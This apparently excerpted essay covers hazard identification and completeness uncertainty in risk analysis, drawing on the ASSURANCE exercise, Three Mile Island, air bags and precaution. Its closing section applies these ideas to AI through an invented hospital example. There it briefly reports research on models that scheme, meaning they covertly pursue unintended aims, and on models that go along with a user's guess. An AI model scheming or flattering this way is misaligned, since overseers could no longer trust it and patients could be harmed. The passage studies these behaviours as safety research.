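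To find hazards, some teams worked back from an accident to its causes, some used HAZOP or similar methods, and some divided the plant into areas and went through checklists of possible releases. Their scenarios differed a lot in detail, but every team found the most important hazardous events. The teams then estimated frequencies and consequences for their own scenarios and for eleven that they all shared.

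Those estimates differed widely. One team calculated an average radius of 125 metres for the area around the plant where a permanent resident would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed each year, while another calculated 1,310 metres. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000.

Much of the disagreement arose because the teams meant different things by the same scenario. For the break in a 10-inch pipe, one team considered 10 metres of pipe and others 800 or 900. One assumed the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, another for 20 hours. The organisers then specified such details and asked the teams to recalculate. The table shows the highest estimated frequency divided by the lowest, before and after this change.

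| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| The arm for unloading trucks breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the spread for the pipes therefore came from the description of the scenario. This was not true of everything, and for the truck's tank the spread grew.

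One team listed four ways the unloading arm could fail, including a truck moving by accident and a badly connected joint. It found general failure data only for a mechanical break and had to guess the figures for the other three. Those guesses dominated its estimate, which was 350 times the next highest team's. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be. But the other teams' figures may be too low if their data didn't cover trucks moving by accident.

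The teams also disagreed about consequences. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed a hole in part of the roof. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas, in calm weather, would reach a concentration that kills 1% of people exposed for half an hour ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. When Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty in the final risk, they gave the definition of the scenario five stars, more than any other source, and gave differences in the initial search two.

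The two stars are reassuring about large ammonia releases but little else. Lauridsen and colleagues warn that the rating would be misleading for accident prevention, because the search methods differ greatly in their ability to find hazards and ways to prevent them. Someone who maintains a pipe needs to know everything that could break it, even if a planner can estimate how far a gas cloud might spread without that information. People also already knew a good deal about how ammonia escapes and what it does. The seven teams agreed, but they could all have missed the same danger, and the exercise did not include a detailed study of human and managerial mistakes.

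One team judged how likely each accident was by counting the independent failures it would require, without using frequencies. It placed the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six teams all placed it among the least likely. Counting barriers ignores their strength, and one very strong barrier can protect better than three weak ones.

### What the Reactor Safety Study had listed before Three Mile Island

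The Reactor Safety Study is a harder test, because a serious accident followed it within four years. On 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to a reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water poured out, but a misleading instrument reading led the operators to think the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

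The study had listed most of these factors. Lewis and colleagues report that it had identified small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human errors as important contributors to the risk. In September 1978, six months before the accident, they complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave these enough priority.

The headings lacked detail. "Human error" covers an operator who forgets to open a valve, which analysts of the time were fairly good at including, but trained people turning down a working safety system because they have good reason to think it is making things worse is much harder to anticipate. The study had also examined only two reactors closely before extending its results to 98 others, and neither was made by the company that built the Three Mile Island reactor. Lewis and colleagues said this added uncertainty that the study had not estimated.

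The missing detail was available elsewhere. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, with the same misleading reading. Such valves had stuck open nine times at the manufacturer's plants before Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. It agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but said this did not explain the fundamental causes. The licensing rules required companies to analyse single failures but not two independent failures together, and the operators' training was limited in the same way.

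So the accident is weak evidence that fault trees can't find such sequences, and stronger evidence that a broad heading on a list can hide an important scenario. *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, a separate statement by a member of the commission, points out that earlier studies, including the Reactor Safety Study, had suggested such conditions would cause far more damage to the core and larger releases of radioactivity than the accident did.

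The study's treatment of fire is a better candidate for a real omission. It concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. In March 1975, months before the final version appeared, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled many of the reactor's safety systems. The study analysed this fire, but the reviewers still named it as a possible exception to their statement that no early signs had appeared of a major accident missing from the study's list.

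### Air bags that worked as designed

Car air bags hurt people in a way that a search for failures could easily miss. American safety rules required the front air bags of the early 1990s to protect an average-sized man who wasn't wearing a seat belt, so the bags had to inflate very fast and hard. Investigators then began to find that the bags had killed children and short drivers in slow crashes they should have survived. Some were babies in rear-facing seats, whose heads were right in front of the bag.

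In many of these crashes, the bag worked as its designers intended. A HAZOP team checking whether it inflated with more or less force than planned would have found nothing wrong. A fault tree for "the bag fails to inflate" would have traced the causes of a different failure. An STPA analyst would have had to ask when inflating the bag could be dangerous, which is the right question, but would still have needed to think of a baby as one of the cases.

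In the 1970s, researchers used animals in place of children and found that an inflating air bag could badly injure a child who was too close to it, so this hazard could have been listed. But how often people sat too close, and how many would die as a result, became clear only after millions of cars with air bags were on the road. Regulators then allowed weaker bags, and later required designs safer for small people. Air bags have saved many more people than they have killed, but an assessor who compared only those totals would have had no reason to redesign them.

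### Completeness uncertainty

Lauridsen and colleagues describe three kinds of uncertainty in a risk analysis. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers, such as how often a valve sticks. Modelling uncertainty is doubt about whether the analyst has combined the numbers correctly. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether she has left out scenarios that matter. In the ASSURANCE exercise, the organisers could measure only parameter uncertainty and had to describe the other two in words.

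More precise probabilities don't reduce completeness uncertainty, because they are probabilities of scenarios already on the list. Suppose an assessor lists three ways a fire could start in a solvent store. She estimates their combined frequency at 0.02 fires a year, and thinks the true figure is between 0.01 and 0.04. She then spends a year testing seals and motors, and narrows the range to 0.018–0.022. But she has never thought about the bin of oily rags, which can heat up and ignite by themselves, adding another 0.03 fires a year. The total is about 0.05, which is above both of her ranges, though the second looks much more trustworthy. Testing more seals wouldn't reveal the missing scenario, but walking round the store with someone who has seen rags catch fire might.

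The Reactor Safety Study gave its result an uncertainty of a factor of five. Lewis and colleagues thought this was too small, mostly because of the study's statistics and thin data. They didn't claim to know whether the estimated risk was too high or too low, a point Lewis also made on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. In January 1979, ten weeks before Three Mile Island, the NRC (1979) responded to their review with a policy statement, withdrawing any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreeing that the peer review before publication had been inadequate.

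Others thought the study was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the committee's review with earlier ones from the Electric Power Research Institute, which American electricity companies fund. It concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk, and couldn't have understated it by as much as a factor of four. That limit is valid only if the study's list included all the accidents that contribute much to the total risk, so the same doubt about whether the list is complete applies to it.

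Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be complete in the mathematical sense, so they asked whether the study had missed anything that would at least double the total risk. Nobody had shown that it had, but some reviewers admitted to a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others argued that some warning of a major accident missing from the list should already have appeared in several hundred reactor-years of operation, so the missing accidents could multiply the risk by only a small factor. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the trees could ever justify high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone could show.

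People can learn of an unlisted danger from operating records, as the factory manager did from the seven unexplained deaths, but rare accidents take a long time to show up in them. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the study had overlooked a sequence that would melt a core on average once every 1,000 reactor-years, there was about a 74% chance that it would not have happened by then.

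## What can be said about dangers that nobody has identified?

People would have noticed a core melt even if its cause had been missing from the Reactor Safety Study's list. The 300 reactor-years without a core melt are therefore evidence about unlisted causes as well as listed ones. An analyst can use a record like this to calculate an upper limit on the risk without knowing what the unlisted causes are.

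### The rule of three

If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, an assessor can be 95% confident that the chance of failure in each trial is at most about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations.

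The rule comes from a short calculation. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials and a p of 1 in 1,000, this is about 0.05. If the true failure rate were higher than 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. For the 300 reactor-years, the limit is 1 in 100 per year. That limit alone would reassure few people living near a reactor, and lowering it to 1 in a million would take three million reactor-years without a meltdown.

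The limit is not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule gives a limit of 1.8%, which is twelve times the old rate. But if the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of no reactions among 167 patients. A doctor would therefore have almost no evidence for treating the risk as 1.8% and rejecting the new agent, or for treating it as zero and accepting it.

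A high limit isn't always the cautious choice, either, because overstating a test's rate of false alarms can make an illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. By the rule of three, the test could give a false alarm in up to 3 of every 13,000 healthy babies, and at that rate the chance that she was ill was about 2%. Winkler and colleagues used what medical experts knew about the test to estimate the rate at 1 in 14,000, which raised the chance to about 5%.

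To cover dangers that nobody has thought of, the assessor has to define failure broadly, for example as "somebody is seriously hurt, for any reason". It also helps to apply the rule once to all kinds of accident together. Suppose none of ten kinds of accident has happened in 3,000 trials. The limit for each kind is 1 in 1,000, and adding up the ten limits gives 1 in 100. But since all 3,000 trials were free of all ten kinds, the limit for the ten together is still 1 in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that combining several of these limits compounds their pessimism.

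The rule fails when the trials aren't independent or don't resemble the conditions that matter. A factory that tests 3,000 seals from one good batch learns very little about the next batch. Workers who have poured solvent safely 3,000 times in winter may still start a fire in July, when more of it evaporates.

Harm can also appear too late for the trials to catch it. The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, generally recommends that 1,500 people take a drug for a long-term, non-life-threatening condition before it goes on sale, but that only 300 to 600 of them take it for six months and 100 for a year. If the drug seriously harms none of them, the upper limit on the risk is 1 in 500 for harm that appears quickly and 3 in 100 for harm that takes a year of treatment to appear. The trials set no limit on the risk of harm that takes ten years to appear.

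### The Good–Turing estimate

When things have already gone wrong many times, the assessor can ask how often the accidents are of a new type. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. Suppose a factory has 200 incident reports, and 12 of them describe a type of incident that appears only once in the file. The chance that the next report will be of a new type is then about

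number of types seen once ÷ number of reports = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

The reason is that a report picked at random from the file will be of a type the other 199 don't contain only if it is one of the 12. The next report to arrive should be of a new type about as often.

The 6% estimate is useful to a manager who thinks her list of hazards is complete. If it is right and the reports are independent, there is about a 46% chance that at least one of the next ten will describe a type of incident that isn't in the file. She can't tell from the estimate whether there is one unseen type or a hundred rare ones, or whether the new incident will be a minor injury or an explosion.

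The estimate fails if future reports come from a different process. A new solvent may bring new types of incident, and workers who fear punishment may report only familiar ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the safety officer sorts the reports. If she files each leak under the joint that leaked, there may be 60 types with a single report, and the estimate rises to 30%. If she uses only "leak", "fire" and "injury", there may be no types with a single report, and the estimate falls to zero. She should sort the reports by differences that would change what the factory does about them.

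### When the calculation itself may be wrong

For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no useful record, and the assessor has to rely on a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the figure is sound. Then

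P(X) = P(X, if A) × P(A) + P(X, if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. She gets

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A missing scenario, like the oily rags in the solvent store, is one such mistake, so the formula covers dangers that nobody has identified as well as slips in arithmetic.

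Assuming that scientists make an error one time in a thousand is not especially harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the leading journals do. Scientists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

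A mistake in the report could mean that the risk is either lower or higher than calculated. If the calculated risk is one in a billion, correcting the mistake can lower it by at most one in a billion but could raise it by much more. For a calculated risk of 10%, the correction would hardly matter in either direction.

The weaker point is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, because there is usually no evidence for it. If the reader puts this risk at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total stays at about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest figure to estimate, and their main example doesn't settle it. Before physicists switched on a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year.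 Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

The safety case did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions like those in the machine. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however lucky it had been. (The rule of three fails for the same reason if a failure would leave nobody to count it.) Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, which made the collider look safer than it had before the correction.

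Adding a second, independent argument for safety lowers the total estimated risk more than getting a smaller estimate from the first argument. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total estimated risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Physicists took a similar approach to the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and separately that stable, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

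*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist at a conference in Oxford mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the argument for such a figure is wrong, a smaller figure would be no more reassuring.

### The line for everything else

In an ordinary risk analysis, an unlisted danger naturally belongs in the extra line that Kaplan and Garrick add to their table of triplets. They were answering critics of the Reactor Safety Study who worried about scenarios nobody had thought of. The extra line makes the list complete by definition, and the worry becomes a question about what probability to give that line.

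They think there is always some evidence, because nothing on that line has happened yet. If it had, somebody would have given it its own line. The analyst can combine this fact with her other knowledge using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

The obvious objection is that the resulting probability is invented, because it depends so much on the analyst's starting assumption. Suppose a solvent store has gone 20 years without an unlisted accident. If the analyst starts by treating every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the theorem gives 1 in 22 for next year. Another common starting point, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, leads to 1 in 42. If she starts with the equivalent of one unlisted accident in 1,000 years at similar stores, she gets 1 in 1,020 from the same evidence. Winkler and colleagues found the same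 sensitivity in their medical example, and concluded that such an analysis can't be considered objective when supposedly neutral starting points lead to such different results.

Still, they recommend choosing the starting point carefully rather than giving up, and there are sometimes good grounds for choosing one. Suppose similar stores have had 50 fires, and 10 of them started in ways that the stores' own assessments had left out. If this analyst's list is about as good as theirs, her listed scenarios account for 80% of the fires she should expect. If those scenarios add up to 0.02 fires a year, the total is 0.025, which leaves 0.005 for the extra line. This estimate is based on records of past fires, so it would be little use for a type of store that nobody has run before.

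The damage is harder to estimate. An unlisted fire probably does about as much damage as a listed one, but an unlisted danger of unknown kind could cause anything from a rash to the loss of the whole site.

Kaplan and Garrick also argue that incompleteness is no reason to reject nuclear reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. This is true, but one analysis may leave out more than another. A town choosing between a familiar kind of power station and an untried one has far more experience of how the familiar one goes wrong.

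### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, thinks that people understand a problem less well when they reduce all these doubts to a single probability. He asks separately how well people know the probabilities and how well they know, or agree on, the outcomes. Combining the two answers gives four conditions.

| | The probabilities are well founded | The probabilities are not |
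|---|---|---|
| **The outcomes are clear and agreed** | Risk | Uncertainty |
| **The outcomes are unclear or disputed** | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

Hansson gives examples of three of them. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, because she can calculate her chances. An explorer who enters an unknown jungle faces uncertainty about the tigers, because he knows what a tiger can do but can only guess how likely one is to attack him. He also faces ignorance, because the jungle may contain dangerous species that nobody has seen. Hansson thinks that analysts of new technology are usually in the jungle but behave as if they were in the casino. He calls this the "tuxedo syndrome".

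For ambiguity, the tourist and the farmer will do, since they accept the same forecast but disagree about whether rain is bad.

Anyone who follows Kaplan and Garrick will object that uncertainty isn't a separate condition, since the explorer can always state his guess about the tigers as a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a practical reason for doing so. People who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

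The categories are more useful for deciding what to do next. If the managers don't know whether the factory's vapour can explode, they can run tests. Tests won't help if the managers and the neighbours agree on how much solvent will reach the river but disagree about whether that matters. And if nobody knows what to test for, the factory needs protection that doesn't depend on identifying the danger first.

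### Protection that needs no estimate

Safety engineers have several kinds of protection against unidentified dangers. The simplest is inherent safety, such as switching to a solvent that doesn't burn, which also protects against causes of fire that nobody has thought of.

A safety factor is a deliberate margin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, engineers commonly build bridges to withstand two or three times the greatest load they expect. If that load is 100 tonnes and the factor is three, the bridge must hold 300 tonnes. The margin protects the bridge against surprises, whether a heavier lorry, a bad batch of steel or a mistake in the drawings. Food regulators have traditionally limited people to one-hundredth of the highest dose that had no visible effect on animals. If that dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for a person weighing 70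 kilograms would be 35 milligrams.

The engineer doesn't need a probability to apply a safety factor of three, but somebody had to choose three over thirty, presumably because bridges built with that factor seldom collapse. The choice therefore relies on the record of past bridges, even if nobody writes that record as a number. A margin also protects only against more of the load it was designed for, so a bridge that can carry three times its expected load may still collapse if a ship hits it.

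Barriers work best against unknown causes when they stop the harm regardless of how it started. Hansson recommends considering sprinklers even if the estimated chance of fire is too low to justify their cost, because the estimate may have missed some causes. Suppose sprinklers cost $2,000 a year and would save $1 million in a fire, and the identified causes add up to 0.001 fires a year. The expected saving is $1,000 a year, which is less than the sprinklers cost. But they would pay for themselves if unidentified causes added another 0.001 fires a year. A building manager can't know the rate of fires from unidentified causes, but judging whether it is likely to be above 0.001 is much easier than estimating it.

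The barriers should also be independent, and people have to maintain the later ones. The encyclopedia entry cites the *Titanic* as a warning, because better construction of the early barriers didn't help much when it led people to neglect the lifeboats.

In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, the risk consultant Epstein adds a reason to take the last barriers seriously. He argues that careful operators remove the common faults first, so when a well-tested plant does fail, the cause is more likely to be a rare and severe combination. The staff may then have to improvise, which is difficult for people trained to follow procedures exactly. He presents the piece as a personal essay, and his evidence comes mainly from software, but the operators at Three Mile Island had this difficulty.

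Monitoring after release is meant to catch dangers that all the earlier safeguards missed. The FDA expects even rigorous testing to miss some of a drug's risks. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. A trial with 1,500 people would have an 86% chance of seeing no cases, but there would be about 100 cases among a million patients. With good monitoring, doctors may notice the danger after the first few cases, as investigators eventually did with the early air bags.

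Monitoring reveals some kinds of harm much sooner than others. Severe liver failure rarely occurs spontaneously, so even a handful of cases among people taking a drug stands out. If a heart drug causes a few more sudden deaths among people who already have heart disease, no individual death will look strange, and only a comparison with similar patients who didn't take the drug will reveal the increase. Relying on monitoring also means assuming that people can remove the cause of harm once they find it, as a company can by withdrawing a drug. They can't do this with an animal that has spread across a continent.

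### Precaution, and how much evidence it needs

Hansson imagines a proposal to release a genetically altered earthworm that improves the soil and will eventually replace the common one. In his example, scientists have answered every specific worry, including those about erosion and disease. He thinks it would still not be irrational to reject the proposal on the ground that it may have harmful effects nobody has thought of.

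The case for refusing depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Banning a harmless worm would deprive farmers of some better harvests, but the government could lift the ban later. Allowing a harmful worm would damage the soil irreversibly. Suppose mistakenly banning the worm would cost $10 million and mistakenly allowing it would cost $10 billion. To minimize expected cost, the government should refuse unless the chance of serious harm is below about 1 in 1,000. Trials in 100 fields with no sign of harm would only bring the upper limit on that chance down to about 3 in 100, even if the fields were independent and typical and any damage showed up quickly.

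Refusing a new product can also cause harm. If the product is a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment, patients will die while regulators wait for more evidence. The FDA accepts smaller trials for such drugs, even though they leave more doubt about side effects. The harms of approving and refusing depend on the case, so we can't assume that the new thing is always the more dangerous choice.

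The main objection to precaution is that anyone could use it to block any action. Every action might have a terrible consequence that nobody can foresee, and if the imagined consequence is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify a ban. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging".

Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't somehow destroy the world, but *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two fears cancel out. Hansson makes a similar point about building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark, which might unforeseeably lead to a nuclear war or prevent one. The two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal, but nobody has any reason to think that one is larger, so nobody has a reason to act on the difference.

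Precaution therefore needs some evidence that one option is more dangerous than another, though it needs much less than proof. With a named danger, the encyclopedia entry's standard is a scientifically plausible indication, such as a worrying but inconclusive test of a new chemical. This standard can't be the whole answer, because the earthworm has passed all its tests. For unnamed dangers, Hansson suggests looking at the action itself:

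- **Asymmetry.** Is there more uncertainty about acting than about not acting?
- **Novelty.** Is this something new and untested?
- **Limits.** Could the effects spread without end, in space or time?
- **Interference.** Does it disturb a complex system, such as the atmosphere, that may not recover?

The earthworm raises concern on all four tests, while the bridge is familiar, stays where it is, and doesn't even have the asymmetry that Hansson treats as necessary. Physicists used the natural collisions to argue that particle colliders weren't doing anything new.

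These criteria are aids to judgement, as Hansson says, and they don't settle how much weight an unnamed danger should get. Few people would reject a new vaccine only because it is novel and acts on a complex system. The criteria are more useful for improving a plan than for rejecting it. If the main objection to the earthworm is that nobody could undo its release, its supporters could breed a sterile version and try it on a small island first.

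## What is the hazard when the system is an advanced AI?

People disagree about what the hazard is with advanced AI. In Hansson's earthworm example, everyone knew that the worm was the hazard, even though nobody could say what harm it might do. "Advanced AI" covers the most capable general-purpose models, the agents built on them (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and their expected successors. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and has no single intended use. The most familiar are language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and produce new text on request.

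In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to summarise patient records. A man comes in with a chest infection and a 60-page record. The model's half-page summary leaves out a penicillin allergy that a nurse noted six years ago. The doctor is in a hurry, reads only the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the man nearly dies. His reaction to the drug is the consequence, and the omission is a reasonable choice for the hazardous event. Different writers would identify the hazard as the model, something it can do, something it tends to do, a flaw in how its developers built it, or the way the hospital works.

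### The model and what it can do

The simplest answer is that the model is the hazard, as the solvent is in the storeroom, but a model's dangers depend on what people do with it, while solvent burns in any building. The hospital could remove the model and have an ordinary program copy each patient's allergies from the database to the top of the page. Testing the model is harder. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) calls language models "multi-hazard systems". A test of the model has no obvious end, because the same model may give a wrong diagnosis in one place and a costly stock-market forecast in another, or help somebody write malware.

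In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model's risks until somebody defines the conditions in which it will operate. She borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a car should drive properly. The hospital's domain might be typed records of adults, in English, up to 80 pages long, for a doctor who can open the original. Testers can then collect a few thousand such records with known allergies and count the omissions.

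Khlaaf defines hazards as "conditions that can result in a system producing harm", and says that people assess risks by the probability and severity of a hazard becoming reality. One of her examples is a language model producing biased text that harms some groups more than others. She rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. This hazard is something the model does in use, and the hospital's version would be "the model produces a summary without a serious allergy". If 5,000 summaries a year concern patients with such an allergy, and the likelihood applies to each summary, "occasional" means between 5 and 500 omissions a year.

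Much of the safety work on the most capable models focuses on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds this focus in the "safety cases" that AI researchers have begun to write. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Testers check for a dangerous capability by asking the model to perform the task. If it can, the developer may block such requests or restrict who can use the model.

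These measures would help the hospital if a visitor used an unlocked computer to ask how to make a poison. They wouldn't help the man with the allergy, because the model harmed him by failing at its task. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) distinguishes models that succeed at something people don't want from models that fail at something people do want. A more capable model might omit fewer allergies but also give better instructions for the poison.

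Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that many of these safety cases rely on tests of a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before release are only part of the argument that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards at the start and keep collecting evidence until the system goes out of use.

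One paper adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC Guide 51 but lists weapons-related capabilities as a "hazardous event", which is an odd use of the term. A model can have a capability for years without anybody using it, just as solvent can sit unused in a drum. The capability is better described as the hazard, and the hazardous event as somebody obtaining instructions that work. This distinction matters for testing because a developer who finds the capability learns little about how often anyone will try to use it.

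Feakins and colleagues also ask whether goal misspecification, which happens when developers train a model towards a goal that differs from what they really want, is a hazardous event only when the damage is catastrophic. Some safety cases cover only catastrophes, which one defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Under Guide 51, the amount of damage describes the consequence, so it doesn't determine whether a misspecified goal is a hazardous event. The same flaw could cause one bad prescription or a disaster, and an assessor who records only disasters will miss the early warnings, like the analyst who counted only fires.

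### What it tends to do, and how it came to do it

A model that can write a good summary may still tend to write a bad one. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, count "power-seeking tendencies, dishonesty, or hazardous goals" among the hazards of AI. A tendency to agree with whoever makes the request is milder but could matter in a hospital. If a doctor asks for a summary of "a simple chest infection", the model may play down signs of heart failure.

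Testers could look for this by running 1,000 records twice, once with the doctor's guess and once without, and counting the warnings that disappear. The developer could then train the model further, or the hospital could keep the guess out of the request. But a tendency may appear only in situations the testers didn't try. Feakins and colleagues mention research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In that research, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, a new training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Figures like these depend on the situations tested, so applying them to a hospital ward requires a further argument.

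Other writers locate the hazard in how the model was developed. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) defines AI hazards as "the underlying causes for the inability to uphold the intended functionality". In their example, a self-driving car detects light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones, and the hazard might be biased training data or a poorly chosen performance measure. Schnitzer and colleagues classify each hazard by the stage of development at which it arises, the kind of method that can deal with it, and whether it affects the software or its wider setting. This helps a company decide who should fix each hazard and when.

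In the hospital, the flaw might be that the model learned from records that list allergies under a separate heading, whereas the nurses here write them in their daily notes. Testers could compare how often the model misses allergies in each kind of record, and the developer could retrain it on notes like the nurses'. The hospital probably couldn't retrain the model itself, or even see the training data.

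By this definition, a model that does what people intended has no hazard. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for assuming that a system is safe if it does what they intended, because the intention itself can lead to harm. If the hospital asks for summaries that a doctor can read in 20 seconds, a model that drops six-year-old notes may be doing what the hospital wanted. The early air bags also did what their designers intended.

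The OECD uses "hazard" differently again. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a pharmacist had noticed the man's allergy in time, the omission would have been an AI hazard rather than an AI incident, and engineers would call it a near miss.

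### The way people use it

The last candidate is a state of the whole system, such as "doctors prescribe without anyone having read the full record". The hospital could test for this by leaving information out of the summaries of fictional patients and seeing how many of the omissions doctors notice. It could then give doctors more time, or have a pharmacist check every prescription against the original record.

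Nobody could find this hazard by testing only the model. Of the 5,000 summaries for patients with a serious allergy, the model omits the allergy in 1%, or 50. Doctors know that it makes mistakes, so they check the original in 90% of cases, and about 5 omissions a year go unnoticed. The developer then releases a better model, which makes one-fifth as many omissions, or 10. Doctors come to trust it and check only 40% of the time, so about 6 omissions a year go unnoticed and patients are slightly worse off than before.

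Each candidate leads the hospital to a different test and a different safeguard:

| Where the hazard is | In the hospital | A test | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | There is a language model on the ward | Summarise thousands of typical records | Use a program that copies allergies from the database |
| A dangerous capability | The model can explain how to make a poison | Ask it to | Block such requests and lock the computers |
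| A tendency | The model goes along with the doctor's guess | Run each record with and without the guess | Keep the guess out of the request |
| A flaw in development | The training records had a different layout | Compare omissions between layouts | Retrain the model on this hospital's records |
| A state of the wider system | Nobody reads the full record | Plant omissions and see who notices | Have a pharmacist check prescriptions |

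The solvent store has the same five candidates for what the hazard could be: the solvent, its ability to burn, a seal's tendency to leak, a fault in the seal's manufacture, or a room full of vapour. Engineers can tolerate this ambiguity because they understand how one leads to another. These links are much less well understood for a language model. Its developers choose the training data, but they can't reliably predict from the data what the model will tend to do. Neither they nor the hospital can predict from the model's error rate how much doctors will trust it.

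It therefore matters more that everyone knows which candidate was tested than which one is called the "hazard". A developer who reports "no hazards found" may mean only that the model couldn't explain how to make a poison. The hospital will usually benefit most from considering the last candidate, because it can change how its doctors work but not how the developer trains the model.

### STPA for AI systems

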